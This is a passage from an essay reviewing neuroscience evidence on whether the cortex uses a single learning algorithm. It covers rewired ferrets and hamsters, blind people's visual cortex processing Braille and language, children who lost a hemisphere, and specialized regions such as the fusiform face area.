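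Sarah Pallas began an experiment on this question as a postdoctoral researcher in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner completed it, according to Georgia State University, where Pallas later had her own laboratory. *Nature* published the results in 2000 alongside Sharma's paper. The ferrets had rewired auditory cortex in only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere normally receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so signals from a light on one side would reach normal visual cortex, while those from a light on the other side would reach the rewired hemisphere.

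The researchers trained the ferrets to go to one reward spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, they showed the light on the side that the normal hemisphere handles. They then showed it in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect. If the ferrets had perceived this light as a sound, they should have gone to the sound spout, but they went to the light spout.

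The rewired hemisphere still had an ordinary visual pathway, so the researchers had to check that this pathway wasn't responsible for the ferrets' responses to light. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reproduce the scores of one ferret. Destroying the LGN and a neighbouring visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side did not significantly affect its ability to detect the light. Destroying the rewired A1 greatly reduced that ability, but the animal could still detect sounds, presumably with help from the auditory cortex in its other hemisphere. The rewired tissue was therefore necessary for the behaviour.

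In a second experiment, the ferrets used the rewired pathway to distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones. Their acuity, the finest stripes they could make out, was lower than with the normal visual pathway. Cannell attributed this to crude surgery. A more specific possible explanation is that A1 received mainly W-cell signals, in which case acuity might have been lower even if A1 processed them exactly as V1 would.

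Swindale's commentary on these results, *Brain development* (2000), connects them with the one-algorithm hypothesis by asking whether the kinds of processing behind different sensations are innate to each area or result from a "general purpose learning algorithm" applied to inputs that carry different information. A Mind Hacks blog post, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), quotes the question and concludes that regional specialization is not genetically predetermined. It also says the ferrets learned to see normally, which their lower acuity contradicts. Ng's account of the tissue learning to see also omits the lower acuity.

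The ferrets' choice of spout shows how they classified the light, but not what they experienced. With only two spouts, a ferret might also choose the one for lights by elimination, because the activity in its A1 was unlike that produced by the training sound. Even if the ferrets did recognize the light as a light, the rest of the brain could have learned to associate activity in A1 with objects in view, since they had lived with the rewired pathway from birth. Much of that learning might have taken place outside A1.

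### Hamsters, and tissue moved between areas

Frost and colleagues published a similar test with hamsters in the same year. They damaged the usual targets of the retinal fibres and the auditory pathway in young animals, creating two new routes from the eye to the cortex. One ran through the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex, and the other through parts of the visual thalamus that normally get little direct input from the eye. The hamsters lacked the usual route through the LGN to V1, but either new route was enough for them to guide their behaviour by sight.

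Hamsters whose visual input was rerouted to the auditory cortex learned to tell visual patterns apart about as well as normal hamsters, but they lost this ability when the researchers removed the auditory cortex. Like the ferret lesions, this result shows that the rewired animals needed the auditory cortex to see. It comes from a different laboratory and a different species, and telling patterns apart is a harder task than noticing that a light has come on.

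Signals don't always become useful when they reach a new area. In roughly the reverse experiment, *Cross-modal neuroplasticity in neonatally enucleated hamsters* (2002), Izraeli, Koay and colleagues removed both eyes from hamsters within 12 hours of birth but left the auditory system intact. Some fibres from the inferior colliculus then grew into the LGN, and in adulthood about 63 per cent of the cells recorded in the visual cortex responded to sound. These responses were mostly weaker and less precisely timed than those in auditory cortex, and they required louder sounds.

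These hamsters were as good as their sighted littermates at detecting faint sounds and no better at telling where a sound came from, although they took longer to stop reacting to a repeated noise. Their visual cortex may not have improved their hearing because their auditory cortex was still working normally, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The result does show that counting the cells in an area that respond to a new sense is a poor way to find out whether the area has taken on a new function, which matters for studies of blind people.

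The boundaries between areas also move after early blindness. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, a review, shows the cortex of an opossum that lost its eyes at birth, in which the visual area was smaller than usual and hearing and touch had taken over part of it. But the areas for the different senses keep similar relative positions in opossums, mice and bats, even though the areas differ greatly in size. Input seems to affect how much cortex a sense gets more than where that cortex lies.

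Other experiments moved the cortex instead of rerouting the nerve fibres. Dennis O'Leary, who proposed the protocortex hypothesis, worked with Brent Stanfield to transplant pieces of fetal rat cortex between the visual region and the region for touch and movement. The transplants ended up with long output fibres to the targets appropriate to their new location. Visual tissue moved to the touch and movement region kept its fibres to the spinal cord, which visual cortex normally loses during development.

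In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the whisker region of newborn rats' somatosensory cortex. In rodents, layer 4 of this region contains barrels, clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker. Visual cortex normally has no barrels. Fibres from the touch part of the thalamus grew into the transplant, and it formed barrels.

The transplants show that young cortex can adopt another area's layout and outputs, as the protocortex hypothesis predicts. They provide less evidence about learning, because the fibres from the thalamus may bring the whisker pattern and the cortical cells may only have to gather around it. The layout also doesn't show that a rat could feel anything with the transplanted tissue.

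### Few animals and early surgery

The most detailed comparison between rewired A1 and V1 used very few animals. Sharma and colleagues used six rewired ferrets and imaged four of them. They report that the regions preferring one tilt were significantly larger in rewired A1, based on a test that treats each animal as one observation and ranks the four rewired animals against the three normal ones. Seven animals can be divided into groups of four and three in 35 ways, so even if every rewired animal ranks above every normal one, the probability of so extreme a result in either direction is 2/35, or about 5.7 per cent. The reported figure of less than 5 per cent therefore requires either a one-sided test or an approximation that isn't very accurate for such small groups.

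The small number of animals hardly matters for the pinwheels, where the difference is fourfold and the animals within each group were similar. It matters more for claims that two things are the same, because a study with few animals can easily miss a real difference. The 42 cells came from a handful of ferrets, so they are not 42 independent pieces of evidence. "Indistinguishable from V1" means that Sharma and colleagues found no difference in tuning, and a modest one could still exist. The same caution applies to the extent of the horizontal connections in rewired A1, which was not significantly different from V1 or normal A1 but varied much more between cases.

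The broader finding is better supported than any of these measurements. Hamsters and ferrets both developed visual responses in cortex that normally serves another sense, and in both species removing the rewired cortex impaired the visual behaviour. Different laboratories did this work over more than two decades. The evidence for tilt maps and reshaped horizontal connections is narrower, since it comes mostly from ferrets and from Sur's laboratory or people who had worked there.

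The timing of the surgery also limits the result. Sharma and colleagues operated one day after birth, before the fibres from the thalamus had entered the main part of the cortex and well before the horizontal connections had begun to form. The result therefore doesn't suggest that an adult's auditory cortex could learn to see. This isn't a problem for the one-algorithm hypothesis, because early surgery is the right test of how areas acquire their abilities, though it can't show whether they still learn in the same way once they have matured.

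Genes have already begun to lay out the areas of the cortex by the time an animal is born. If rewiring worked only before this early layout affected the circuits, it would reveal little about the areas that develop later. The rewired animals do at least show that the early differences between A1 and V1 don't prevent A1 from developing useful visual responses.

### The limits set by auditory tissue

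Steven Pinker, a psychologist who argues that much of the mind's structure is innate, used the ferrets in *The Blank Slate* (2002) to show how limited this flexibility is. According to Pilotti's review of the book, Pinker argues that the rewired ferrets can process visual information, but that their representation of the visual field is fuzzier and less organized, and that their auditory areas perform nearly the same basic operations on signals as they would have without the rewiring.

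The pinwheel counts show that the maps really are disorganized, which suggests that auditory tissue has some structure of its own that visual input can't completely override. This weakens the claim that any piece of young cortex could do any other's job equally well. It is still compatible with a common learning rule, because the same rule would produce different maps if it started from different wiring, and A1 receives its input through fibres that spread out in a pattern suited to sound.

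The other part of Pinker's argument almost states operational uniformity. If auditory cortex can support vision using the operations it would have performed on sound, then those operations must suit both senses. His point counts against the idea that input creates a new kind of processing from nothing, but it doesn't show that A1 and V1 process signals differently. If anything, it suggests that they process signals in the same way.

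Some of the auditory structure survives rewiring. In a later paper, *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) report that rewiring changes the connections between A1 and the opposite hemisphere, but that the fibres from the thalamus to A1 keep their usual pattern. The new input can therefore reorganize connections within the cortex more easily than it can change the fibres that carry it there.

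Most of the early rewiring experiments tried to remove as much auditory input as possible. When Pallas's laboratory left some of it in place, the auditory cortex contained some cells that responded to sound, some that responded to light, and some that responded to both. According to Georgia State University, the remaining auditory function was impaired. A piece of cortex can evidently take on part of another sense's work while continuing its own, but it does its own less well. If A1 were a general learner with spare capacity, one might have expected it to handle both senses well. But any learner with a fixed number of neurons would do worse if it had to share them between two senses.

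Some of the mixture may have been there from the start. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* describes recordings from anesthetized, untrained normal ferrets, made to find out how many cells in auditory cortex respond to visual stimuli or respond differently to sound when a visual stimulus accompanies it. Visual signals reach normal auditory cortex, so the surgery might only strengthen existing connections. That could explain a weak response to light, but it doesn't readily explain an orderly map of tilts, especially as Sharma's camera detected no visual activity in the A1 of normal ferrets.

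Mice normally learn to fear a sound more quickly than a light, as MIT News explained in 2004. When Sur's laboratory routed visual signals into the auditory pathway of mice, those mice learned to fear a light faster than normal mice did. The advantage seems to come from the pathway rather than from sound itself. The experiment shows that the route a signal takes can affect how quickly an animal learns from it, even when the input stays the same. It isn't evidence about cortical learning rules, because the learning depends on the amygdala, a structure outside the neocortex that is important for fear.

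### Learning from the input or switching on a stored programme

Visual signals could change A1 in two ways. The cortex might learn from patterns in the signals, so that different patterns would produce different circuits. Neuroscientists call this kind of influence instructive. Alternatively, the signals might switch on a visual programme already stored in the tissue, which is called a permissive influence. The one-algorithm hypothesis requires the instructive kind. Zhu considered the stored-programme explanation when comparing cortex to stem cells.

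Normal V1 doesn't seem to learn its map from what the animal sees, which makes this explanation more plausible. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers let kittens see with only one eye at a time, so the two eyes never saw the same image at once. The maps of tilt for the two eyes still matched precisely. Researchers inferred that the map depends on a built-in scaffold of horizontal connections. If V1 has such a scaffold, the genes that build it are also present in every cell of A1, and visual activity would need little extra genetic information to switch them on there.

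Sharma and colleagues argue that visual input was instructive in their ferrets, meaning that it shaped the cortical connections rather than just switching on a stored programme. The visual signals arrived before the horizontal connections had formed, in an area where those connections normally develop quite differently. The resulting pattern was intermediate between those of A1 and V1, with connections linking regions that respond to lines of similar tilt. A simple switch would be expected to produce either the ordinary auditory pattern or the ordinary visual one. The argument is fair but not conclusive, because a stored programme running in unsuitable tissue might also produce an imperfect copy of V1.

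The type of input gives the instructive account a little more support. Rewired A1 gets its input mainly from W cells and V1 mainly from X and Y cells, yet tuning is about equally sharp in both areas. A programme that depended on particular signals from X and Y cells would have had trouble starting in rewired A1, but one triggered by any activity typical of the retina would start equally well with either input.

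A more decisive experiment would change the content of the visual signals and nothing else. Researchers could raise one group of rewired ferrets in surroundings with only vertical stripes and another with only horizontal ones. If A1 learns from its input, most of its cells should come to prefer the orientation the animal saw. If the input only triggers a built-in programme, both groups should develop cells for every orientation. The retina's spontaneous activity before the eyes open would complicate the results, since the cortex might learn from it before the animals see any stripes.

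Even a clearly instructive result would leave the learning algorithm unidentified, because different algorithms can produce similar tuning, as Saxe's models showed.

### Whether the two areas were alike already

Makin and Krakauer argue that the ferret experiments don't show a cortical area acquiring a new function. They say real reorganization requires a new input, a new computation that the normal area doesn't perform, and evidence that both matter to the animal's behaviour. The input was new, and the tilt map looks like a new computation, but they object that the animal doesn't need the map to detect a light. A simpler explanation is that A1 could already detect signals of any kind, including those produced by light.

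Light detection accounts well for the choice between two spouts, but the ferrets also distinguished wide stripes from narrow ones, and Frost's hamsters told patterns apart. Those tasks require information about how light is arranged in space. Whether the animals used the tilt-preferring cells is still uncertain, because removing A1 also removes all its other visual cells.

Makin and Krakauer point out that A1 and V1 start out with the same basic circuit, which is much like the canonical microcircuit. They quote a similar suggestion from Sur's group, that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Georgia State University also says that the ferret experiments show how similar the circuits in different cortical areas are.

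This is evidence against the view that cortex can become anything, but the similarity between a primary auditory area and a primary visual area modestly supports Mountcastle's proposal of operational uniformity. It supports the one-algorithm hypothesis less, since an operation that A1 would have performed anyway needn't be learned. The ferret results are consistent with a shared operation, a shared way of learning, or some of each, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between these possibilities.

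The similarity between sensory areas also limits how far these results generalize. The rewired areas were auditory and somatosensory cortex, which both normally process signals from a sense organ. Schlaggar and O'Leary moved tissue from one primary sensory area to another. O'Leary and Stanfield went a little further by including the motor region in their transplants, but they tested where fibres ended up, not what the tissue could do. Even the anterior field, where Sharma's group found tuning like that in V1, receives signals directly from the auditory thalamus.

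Makin and Krakauer therefore consider it an open question whether the same thing would happen if visual signals went to prefrontal cortex, which lacks some of the features that primary sensory areas share. An animal that developed orientation maps there and used them to see would provide much stronger evidence for a single learning algorithm than another experiment that rewired primary auditory cortex. Failure would be harder to interpret, because prefrontal cortex might learn in a different way, or it might use the same learning rule but lack the layer 4 connections needed to use signals from the eye.

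## What blindness and loss of a hemisphere show in people

The rewiring experiments gave one sensory area the signals of another. Blindness allows a harder test, because the visual cortex of people who have never seen responds to sentences and arithmetic as well as to touch and sound. Their visual cortex has lost its usual input without any surgery to redirect nerve fibres, so signals from elsewhere no longer have to compete with vision. Most studies call the region the occipital cortex, the back part of the brain that contains V1 and many other visual areas.

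### Reading by touch

In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had lost their sight early in life while they read Braille, measuring blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. Touch tasks activated V1 and other visual areas in the blind readers but reduced activity there in sighted people. *The Plastic Human Brain Cortex* (Pascual-Leone, Amedi and colleagues, 2005) reports that V1 also responded, though less, when blind people compared angles or widths by touch, but not when they just swept a finger over meaningless dots. In a follow-up, *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind*, eight skilled readers judged whether strings of eight Braille letters were words, and V1 became active whichever index finger they used.

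The visual cortex of the blinded hamsters responded to sound, but the animals heard no better than sighted hamsters. Likewise, activity in V1 on a scan doesn't show that V1 helps people read. Testing that requires disrupting V1 and seeing whether reading gets worse.

In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted activity in the visual cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses that disturb the neurons beneath it. Pulses over the back of the head made early-blind people misidentify Braille characters and raised Roman letters. Makin and Krakauer report that the volunteers made twice as many errors reading Braille as when the coil fired into the air. They knew they were touching Braille, but said that the dots felt "flatter", and some felt dots that weren't there. The same stimulation had no effect on sighted people's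 sense of touch, so the noise and jolt of the pulses can't explain the errors. The TMS study is stronger evidence than the scans because the researchers changed the activity of the visual cortex and reading changed with it.

Pascual-Leone's group describes a woman in whom strokes had the same result. She had been blind from birth, learned Braille at six and could read 120 to 150 symbols a minute. After strokes on both sides of her occipital cortex, she could no longer read Braille. She could still feel the dots, tell coins apart and pick out her house key, but she couldn't judge the distance between dots.

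Makin and Krakauer question Cohen's result because stimulating the visual cortex disrupted reading more than stimulating the touch cortex for the reading hand. Even if V1 contributed to reading, they argue, it shouldn't matter more than the touch cortex. They add that the effects of repeated pulses spread beyond the target. They also suspect that the errors may have little to do with touch, since stimulating V1 also impairs blind people's processing of word meanings. *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming* (Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout, 2007) reported the same odd pattern, with errors increasing after stimulation of the occipital cortex but not the touch cortex.

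An experiment with single, timed pulses may help explain the pattern. When the pulse hit the touch cortex 20 to 40 milliseconds after a Braille character touched the finger, blind people sometimes didn't notice the character at all. When it hit the visual cortex after 50 to 80 milliseconds, they usually noticed a touch but couldn't tell which character it was. Reading seems to need the touch cortex first and the visual cortex slightly later, so how much stimulating either one disrupts reading may depend on when the pulses arrive. The stroke patient's trouble with distances also suggests that the difficulty isn't purely with language. V1's own role is less certain, because neither TMS nor a large stroke affects V1 alone.

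### Words and sums in the visual cortex

Braille involves shapes laid out in space, as vision does, but spoken language is much further from anything V1 does in a sighted person. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people born blind listened to words, judged their meanings or thought of a verb to go with a noun. All these tasks engaged the occipital cortex, but similar tasks didn't engage it in sighted people. The responses were stronger for meaningful words and for sentences with more complex grammar, and people with stronger responses did better on tests of grammar. Arithmetic also engaged the occipital cortex, more so when the problems were harder.

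A 2011 study by Marina Bedny and colleagues is the usual reference for language processing in the occipital cortex of blind people. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* cites it for the view that this cortex has properties like those of the classical language areas. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, a 2025 paper, treats occipital responses to language as a challenge to the idea that only specialized areas can process language.

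Amir Amedi and colleagues asked blind people to recall abstract words, and V1 became active even though they had nothing to hear or touch. Those with more activity in V1 recalled more words, and the blind group remembered more than sighted people of the same age. In a later experiment, TMS over the left occipital cortex made blind people worse at thinking of verbs.

Some of these responses may be cruder than the word "language" implies. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that spoken words activated early visual areas in people born blind, but that the activity patterns carried little information about fine differences in meaning. Those areas might help people understand sentences but not single words, and it is still uncertain whether they help with meaning at all. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* (2018) found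 activity in and around V1 that followed the rhythm of intelligible speech. This suggests that these areas respond partly to the sound itself, perhaps through existing pathways between the auditory and visual areas.

### Three readings

Bedny's interpretation comes closest to the one-algorithm hypothesis. She proposes that the cortex is general-purpose tissue at birth, or "cognitively pluripotent", and that an area's function depends on the signals it receives as it develops. If V1 receives no input from the eyes, signals from the areas for language and planning may dominate it and cause it to take on some of their functions.

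Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Roy Hamilton proposed in 2001 that each cortical area has its own task, such as locating an object, and uses signals from whichever sense suits that task best. For the areas we call visual, that sense is usually vision. In a blind person, these areas would keep their tasks but use sound or touch instead.

Makin and Krakauer argue that the visual areas of sighted people already receive weak signals from the other senses. In their view, blindness strengthens these connections but doesn't give the areas a new kind of computation.

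| | General-purpose tissue | Same task, new input | Stronger existing connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What visual areas do in people born blind | whatever their inputs support, including language | what they do in sighted people | what they could already do, but more strongly |
| Non-visual signals in sighted people's visual areas | not required | possible, though vision normally dominates | present but weak |
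| Loss of sight in adulthood | much less change than blindness from birth | the same task, if other signals reach the area | fast changes, with no new wiring |

If areas keep their tasks, operational uniformity is harder to defend, because an area that computes location does something different from one that computes shape. Both could still have learned their tasks by the same rule. Strengthened connections are also compatible with a single learning rule, but don't require one.

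### Areas that keep their task

There is good evidence that the higher visual areas, which receive signals that V1 has already processed, keep their usual tasks in blind people. Laurence and Margolis (2015) collect much of it in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*. In one experiment, Laurent Renier and colleagues played piano chords from different places to people who had been blind since birth or infancy. Part of the right occipital cortex was more active when participants judged where a chord came from than when they judged which chord it was. It was also more active when they judged which finger the researchers had touched than when they judged the kind of touch. In sighted people, this region helps to locate things by eye. Another group found that an area for visual motion responded in blind people to sounds moving left or right.

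In sighted people, a region on the underside of the visual cortex responds to tools and other artefacts nearer the midline of the brain, and to animals and faces further out. Brad Mahon and colleagues asked sighted people and people born blind to judge the size of artefacts and animals from their spoken names, and found the same layout in both groups. Many researchers had assumed that the layout comes from how the things look, but seeing can't have produced it in the blind group. People also learn about tools and animals through touch and conversation, however.

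Experiments with sensory substitution devices, such as the camera and tongue grid in Ng's lecture, give a similar result. Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues trained blind people and blindfolded sighted people for up to 90 minutes on a device that converts a camera's image into sound. The volunteers then judged either the shape of a simple figure or its position. In both groups, judging shape activated areas that sighted people use to recognize objects by sight, and judging position activated areas they use to locate objects. Ninety minutes is probably too short for the cortex to build these divisions from scratch.

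*Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, a 2012 study, also trained people to tell shapes apart without sight, but only the blind participants showed significant activity in the occipital cortex. Mental pictures are unlikely to have caused this activity, because these participants had never seen anything.

Cannell counted sensory substitution devices and echolocation among his "decisive" evidence against evolved modules. But echolocation, like Ng's buzzing belt, may not involve one cortical area taking over another's function. With practice, people might be able to do much of it using an ordinary auditory cortex.

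Activity in a blind person's visual cortex can feel like touch. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) reports that magnetic pulses over the occipital cortex made some blind people feel touches on their fingers, while blindfolded sighted people saw flashes. Which finger felt the touch depended on where the pulse landed. This counts against the old theory that each sensory area always produces its own kind of sensation. It also shows more about sensation than the ferrets' choice of spout did, because people can describe what they feel.

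Research on deafness supports the same conclusion as the work on blindness. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating objects at the edge of their view. They lose this advantage when researchers cool, and so temporarily silence, a part of the auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds. Cooling A1 does not affect their vision. A1 did become necessary for some visual behaviour in the rewired ferrets, but surgeons had given it direct input from the eye. Losing its normal input is apparently not enough to turn A1 into a visual area. The auditory system can also still work later, since children born deaf can learn to understand speech through cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. Children who receive implants before their first birthday benefit substantially, but some who receive them after age seven also gain a reasonable amount of hearing.

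### Connections that were already there

Wearing a blindfold for five days is enough to change how sighted people use their visual cortex. Pascual-Leone's group describes a volunteer whose V1 barely responded to touch on the first day, responded strongly by the fifth, and largely stopped responding within hours of the blindfold's removal. In *Rapid and reversible recruitment of early visual cortex for touch*, TMS over the occipital cortex on the fifth day made blindfolded people worse at recognizing Braille characters. It had no such effect on people without blindfolds, or on the blindfolded group a day after the blindfolds came off.

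New long-range fibres could hardly grow and vanish so quickly, so sighted people must already have a route from touch to the visual cortex. This is Makin and Krakauer's best evidence, although it doesn't show that the same mechanism explains how the cortex changes over a lifetime of blindness. Pascual-Leone and colleagues think lasting new pathways may form after existing ones are strengthened, and they cite evidence of a stronger connection between the touch cortex and the visual cortex in people who went blind early.

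Makin and Krakauer also cite scans of sighted people in which researchers could partly tell what kind of object had made a sound from activity in the visual cortex. The patterns for different kinds of object were clearer in blind people, and resembled those that sight produces in sighted people. This could mean that visual areas keep their usual tasks in blind people, or that blindness strengthens existing connections. The two explanations are hard to tell apart for the higher visual areas.

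Makin and Krakauer add that when surgeons remove dense cataracts from children as old as twelve, the children immediately see something and even experience visual illusions. They argue that if other functions had taken over the visual cortex, the surgery should achieve little or the takeover should take a long time to reverse. The argument has two weaknesses. Some light may have passed through the cataracts before surgery, and a piece of cortex might take on a second function without losing its capacity for the first.

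Language is the hardest case for both of these readings, because understanding sentences isn't the usual task of any visual area, and sighted people's visual cortex shows little sign of doing it. Makin and Krakauer reply that the language experiments have too many possible confounds to be decisive. Xiao and colleagues consider the strict definition of reorganization reasonable, but doubt that strengthening existing inputs could produce responses that depend on the task and grow with its difficulty.

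I don't think that objection is conclusive if the signals come from the frontal cortex, whose own activity grows with difficulty. An area that only received a copy of those signals would show the same increase. The TMS experiment with verbs is better evidence that the occipital cortex contributes something, but it doesn't show what it contributes.

Infants provide another way to compare the readings. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how closely activity in different brain areas rises and falls together at rest in 475 infants about two weeks old, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, activity in visual areas correlated more strongly with activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, the reverse was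 true. The infants' higher visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, and their V1 was between those of the two adult groups.

So the close relation between visual and prefrontal cortex in blind adults seems to be there from the start, and seeing weakens it. Makin and Krakauer would expect an existing connection, but Bedny's account also needs one, to carry language signals to the visual cortex. The finer pattern supports Bedny's account more. In blind adults, activity in the occipital areas that respond to language is most strongly correlated with activity in the prefrontal areas that respond to language, and Tian and colleagues found no such match in infants. They warn that the areas may lie in slightly different places in an infant's brain, which could hide a match. Correlated activity also doesn't prove that two areas are directly connected.

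The age at which people lose their sight matters more for some functions than for others. Xiao and colleagues report stronger or more differentiated responses to speech and mathematics in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, as Bedny's account predicts. But people who go blind later also develop responses to voices in a visual area that normally helps recognize faces. Even in people born without eyes, V1 and its neighbours still have connections that follow the map of the visual field.

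No single explanation covers all these findings. The idea that areas keep their usual tasks explains the higher visual areas well, strengthened connections explain the blindfold experiments, and the idea that cortex is general-purpose tissue gives the most natural account of language. None of the findings requires an unusual way of learning. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals*, a 2019 modelling study, attributes the language responses to Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that fire together. This rule is simple enough that it could operate throughout the cortex.

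### Children who lose a hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Zhu and Sutskever both cited people who had recovered from such an operation. Laurence and Margolis describe a boy, known as EB, whose surgeons removed his left hemisphere when he was two and a half. In most right-handed people that hemisphere dominates language. EB recovered much of his language within about two years, and at 14 his results were close to normal. He had some difficulty reading words that sound alike and words borrowed from other languages.

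Scans showed that EB's language areas were in the right hemisphere, mirroring their usual positions in the left. This suggests that each hemisphere has places suited to language and that one set can work without the other. Sutskever had drawn a broader conclusion from cases like this, that cortical regions can't have fixed locations. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right hemisphere normally does some language processing, and that damage to it early in life can also impair language. EB's right hemisphere may therefore have expanded a role it already had.

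EB was also lucky that his illness hadn't involved epilepsy and had left his right hemisphere healthy, whereas most children who need the operation have some damage on both sides. Children who have strokes around the time of birth often recover poorly, and most have lifelong problems with movement, thinking or behaviour, although some develop normal language. Being young does seem to help, since adults who lose their language after a stroke on the left also begin to use the matching areas on the right but recover much less. Researchers don't know whether this is because the adult brain is less adaptable or because the two hemispheres have grown different by then.

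The rest of the cortex can't always make up for damage to the same area in both hemispheres, even when the damage happens very early. A boy called Adam suffered such damage to his visual cortex when he was one day old. At 16, he still couldn't recognize faces. He could answer questions about objects such as tools normally or nearly so, but he did no better than chance on questions about living things, including questions that had nothing to do with their appearance.

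Adam's case is a serious problem for the idea that any piece of cortex can take over any function, but less of a problem for the one-algorithm hypothesis. His remaining cortex may have been able to learn about animals and faces but lacked the connections to bring it the right signals. The evidence from Adam and EB is also limited because each is a single case.

### Whether this flexibility favours innate organization

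The philosophers Laurence and Margolis argue that these findings support nativism about concepts. They define nativism as the view that people learn with the help of many innate systems, each specialized for a subject such as number, faces or other minds. The opposing view, empiricism, holds that people learn almost entirely through a few general-purpose systems. Empiricism is similar to the one-algorithm hypothesis, but it concerns the whole mind and not just the cortex.

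Laurence and Margolis call the evidence "constrained plasticity", meaning that the brain changes, but within narrow limits. Blind people use the motion area for motion and the location area for location, EB's language moved to the mirror-image areas, and Adam's knowledge of animals never recovered. They also cite mice with a mutation that prevents neurons from releasing any chemical signals. At birth, these mice's brains looked almost the same as their littermates', with the usual cortical layers and fibre pathways. Laurence and Margolis conclude that innate specialization best explains these findings, but allow that further evidence could overturn this conclusion.

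The argument works well against the idea that cortex is equally ready for anything, but less well against a common learning algorithm. Suppose two patches of cortex follow the same learning rule, but one is connected to areas that control head and hand movements, and the other to areas involved in naming things. Given only sounds, the first patch would tend to learn where they come from and the second what they are. Both would then perform the tasks that Laurence and Margolis attribute to specialized systems, although only the connections were innate. The mutant mice are consistent with this, since they show that fibre pathways can form without any signalling. But they died at birth, so they provide no evidence of what their cortex would have learned or how.

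Laurence and Margolis also do not address the visual cortex's responses to language, which are the least constrained of the changes in blind people. An innate system for vision or spatial location gives no obvious reason to expect these responses.

When literate people read, the same small region on the left side of the visual cortex becomes active, to within a few millimetres, whatever their language. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a system for it, so a consistent location can't by itself be evidence of an innate system for a particular subject. Laurence and Margolis accept this, and suggest that the region has an innate computation and innate connections that happen to suit reading. But *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing*, a 2023 study, suggests that in blind people the region may serve language more generally, not just the forms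 of written words, even though its connections probably stay much the same. If so, blindness can change the region's task while leaving its connections largely unchanged.

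## Evidence that cortical regions are specialized

The reading area is one of several small regions that each have a particular function and are in nearly the same place in nearly everyone. Critics of the one-algorithm hypothesis often cite these regions, because a general learning algorithm could presumably result in a different layout in each brain.

### Selective losses after local damage

Before brain scanners existed, researchers learned what a brain region does mainly by studying people who had damaged it through a stroke or injury. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) reviews several kinds of case. Damage to one part of the underside of the brain can selectively impair face perception. Damage in or near a neighbouring region makes it hard for people to perceive the layout of their surroundings and to know where they are.

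Recognizing faces and recognizing bodies seem to depend on partly separate tissue. Damage to a region on the side of the brain, or TMS over it, makes people worse at perceiving bodies without affecting faces. A selective loss of face recognition is weaker evidence of specialization on its own. All faces have the same parts in the same arrangement, so telling two people apart may be harder than telling a chair from a cup, and mild damage to a general visual system would then affect faces first. But if faces were only harder to recognize, the damage that impairs body perception should have impaired face perception too.

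A stroke seldom destroys all of one functional region and nothing else, so clean cases are rare. Losing an ability also doesn't show whether it was learned or inborn, as Cannell recognized. Damage soon after birth is more informative. Adam, whose brain was damaged that early, never became able to recognize faces.

### Areas for faces, places, bodies and language

Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, uses functional MRI, a type of scan based on blood flow, to look for specialized regions in healthy people. Her laboratory identified the fusiform face area (FFA), the parahippocampal place area and the extrastriate body area, which respond to faces, places and bodies respectively.

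Many imaging studies report only that a task activates one region more than other regions. Kanwisher applies a stricter standard, requiring that the region respond more to one kind of thing than to any other. Each volunteer first has a short "localizer" scan while looking at, for example, faces and objects. The researchers mark the voxels, the small cubes that make up the scan, that responded clearly more strongly to faces. They then use separate data to measure how those voxels respond to new pictures.

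The separate data matter because some voxels will seem to prefer faces by chance. Suppose a researcher searches 2,000 voxels whose signals are only noise, and marks any voxel with a preference for faces strong enough to arise by chance only one time in 200. About ten voxels will pass. They will look like a small face area in the data used to choose them, but their preference will vanish in a second scan.

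Kanwisher also wants the difference in response to be large. The three regions she describes respond about twice as strongly to their preferred category as to anything else, for example with a 2 per cent rise in signal instead of 1 per cent. She locates the regions in each person separately, because averaging over a group blurs small regions and makes them look less selective than they are.

Once researchers can find a region reliably, they can test rival accounts of what it does. The place area responds just as strongly to a room without furniture as to the same room furnished, so it seems to respond to the layout of the space rather than the objects in it. The FFA responds to cartoon faces and cats' faces as well as photographs of people. Kanwisher argues that the evidence rules out some researchers' suggestion that the FFA distinguishes between similar members of any familiar category,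 such as birds for a birdwatcher.

Language was harder to localize. Paul Broca announced in 1861 that speech depended on the left frontal lobe, but later studies linked the area named after him to music, actions, working memory and much else. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, scanned people individually and found that some parts of Broca's area respond quite specifically to language, while the parts around them respond to a wide range of demanding tasks. The Kanwisher Lab now also lists regions for speech, music and thinking about other people's thoughts, each in about the same place in virtually every normal person.

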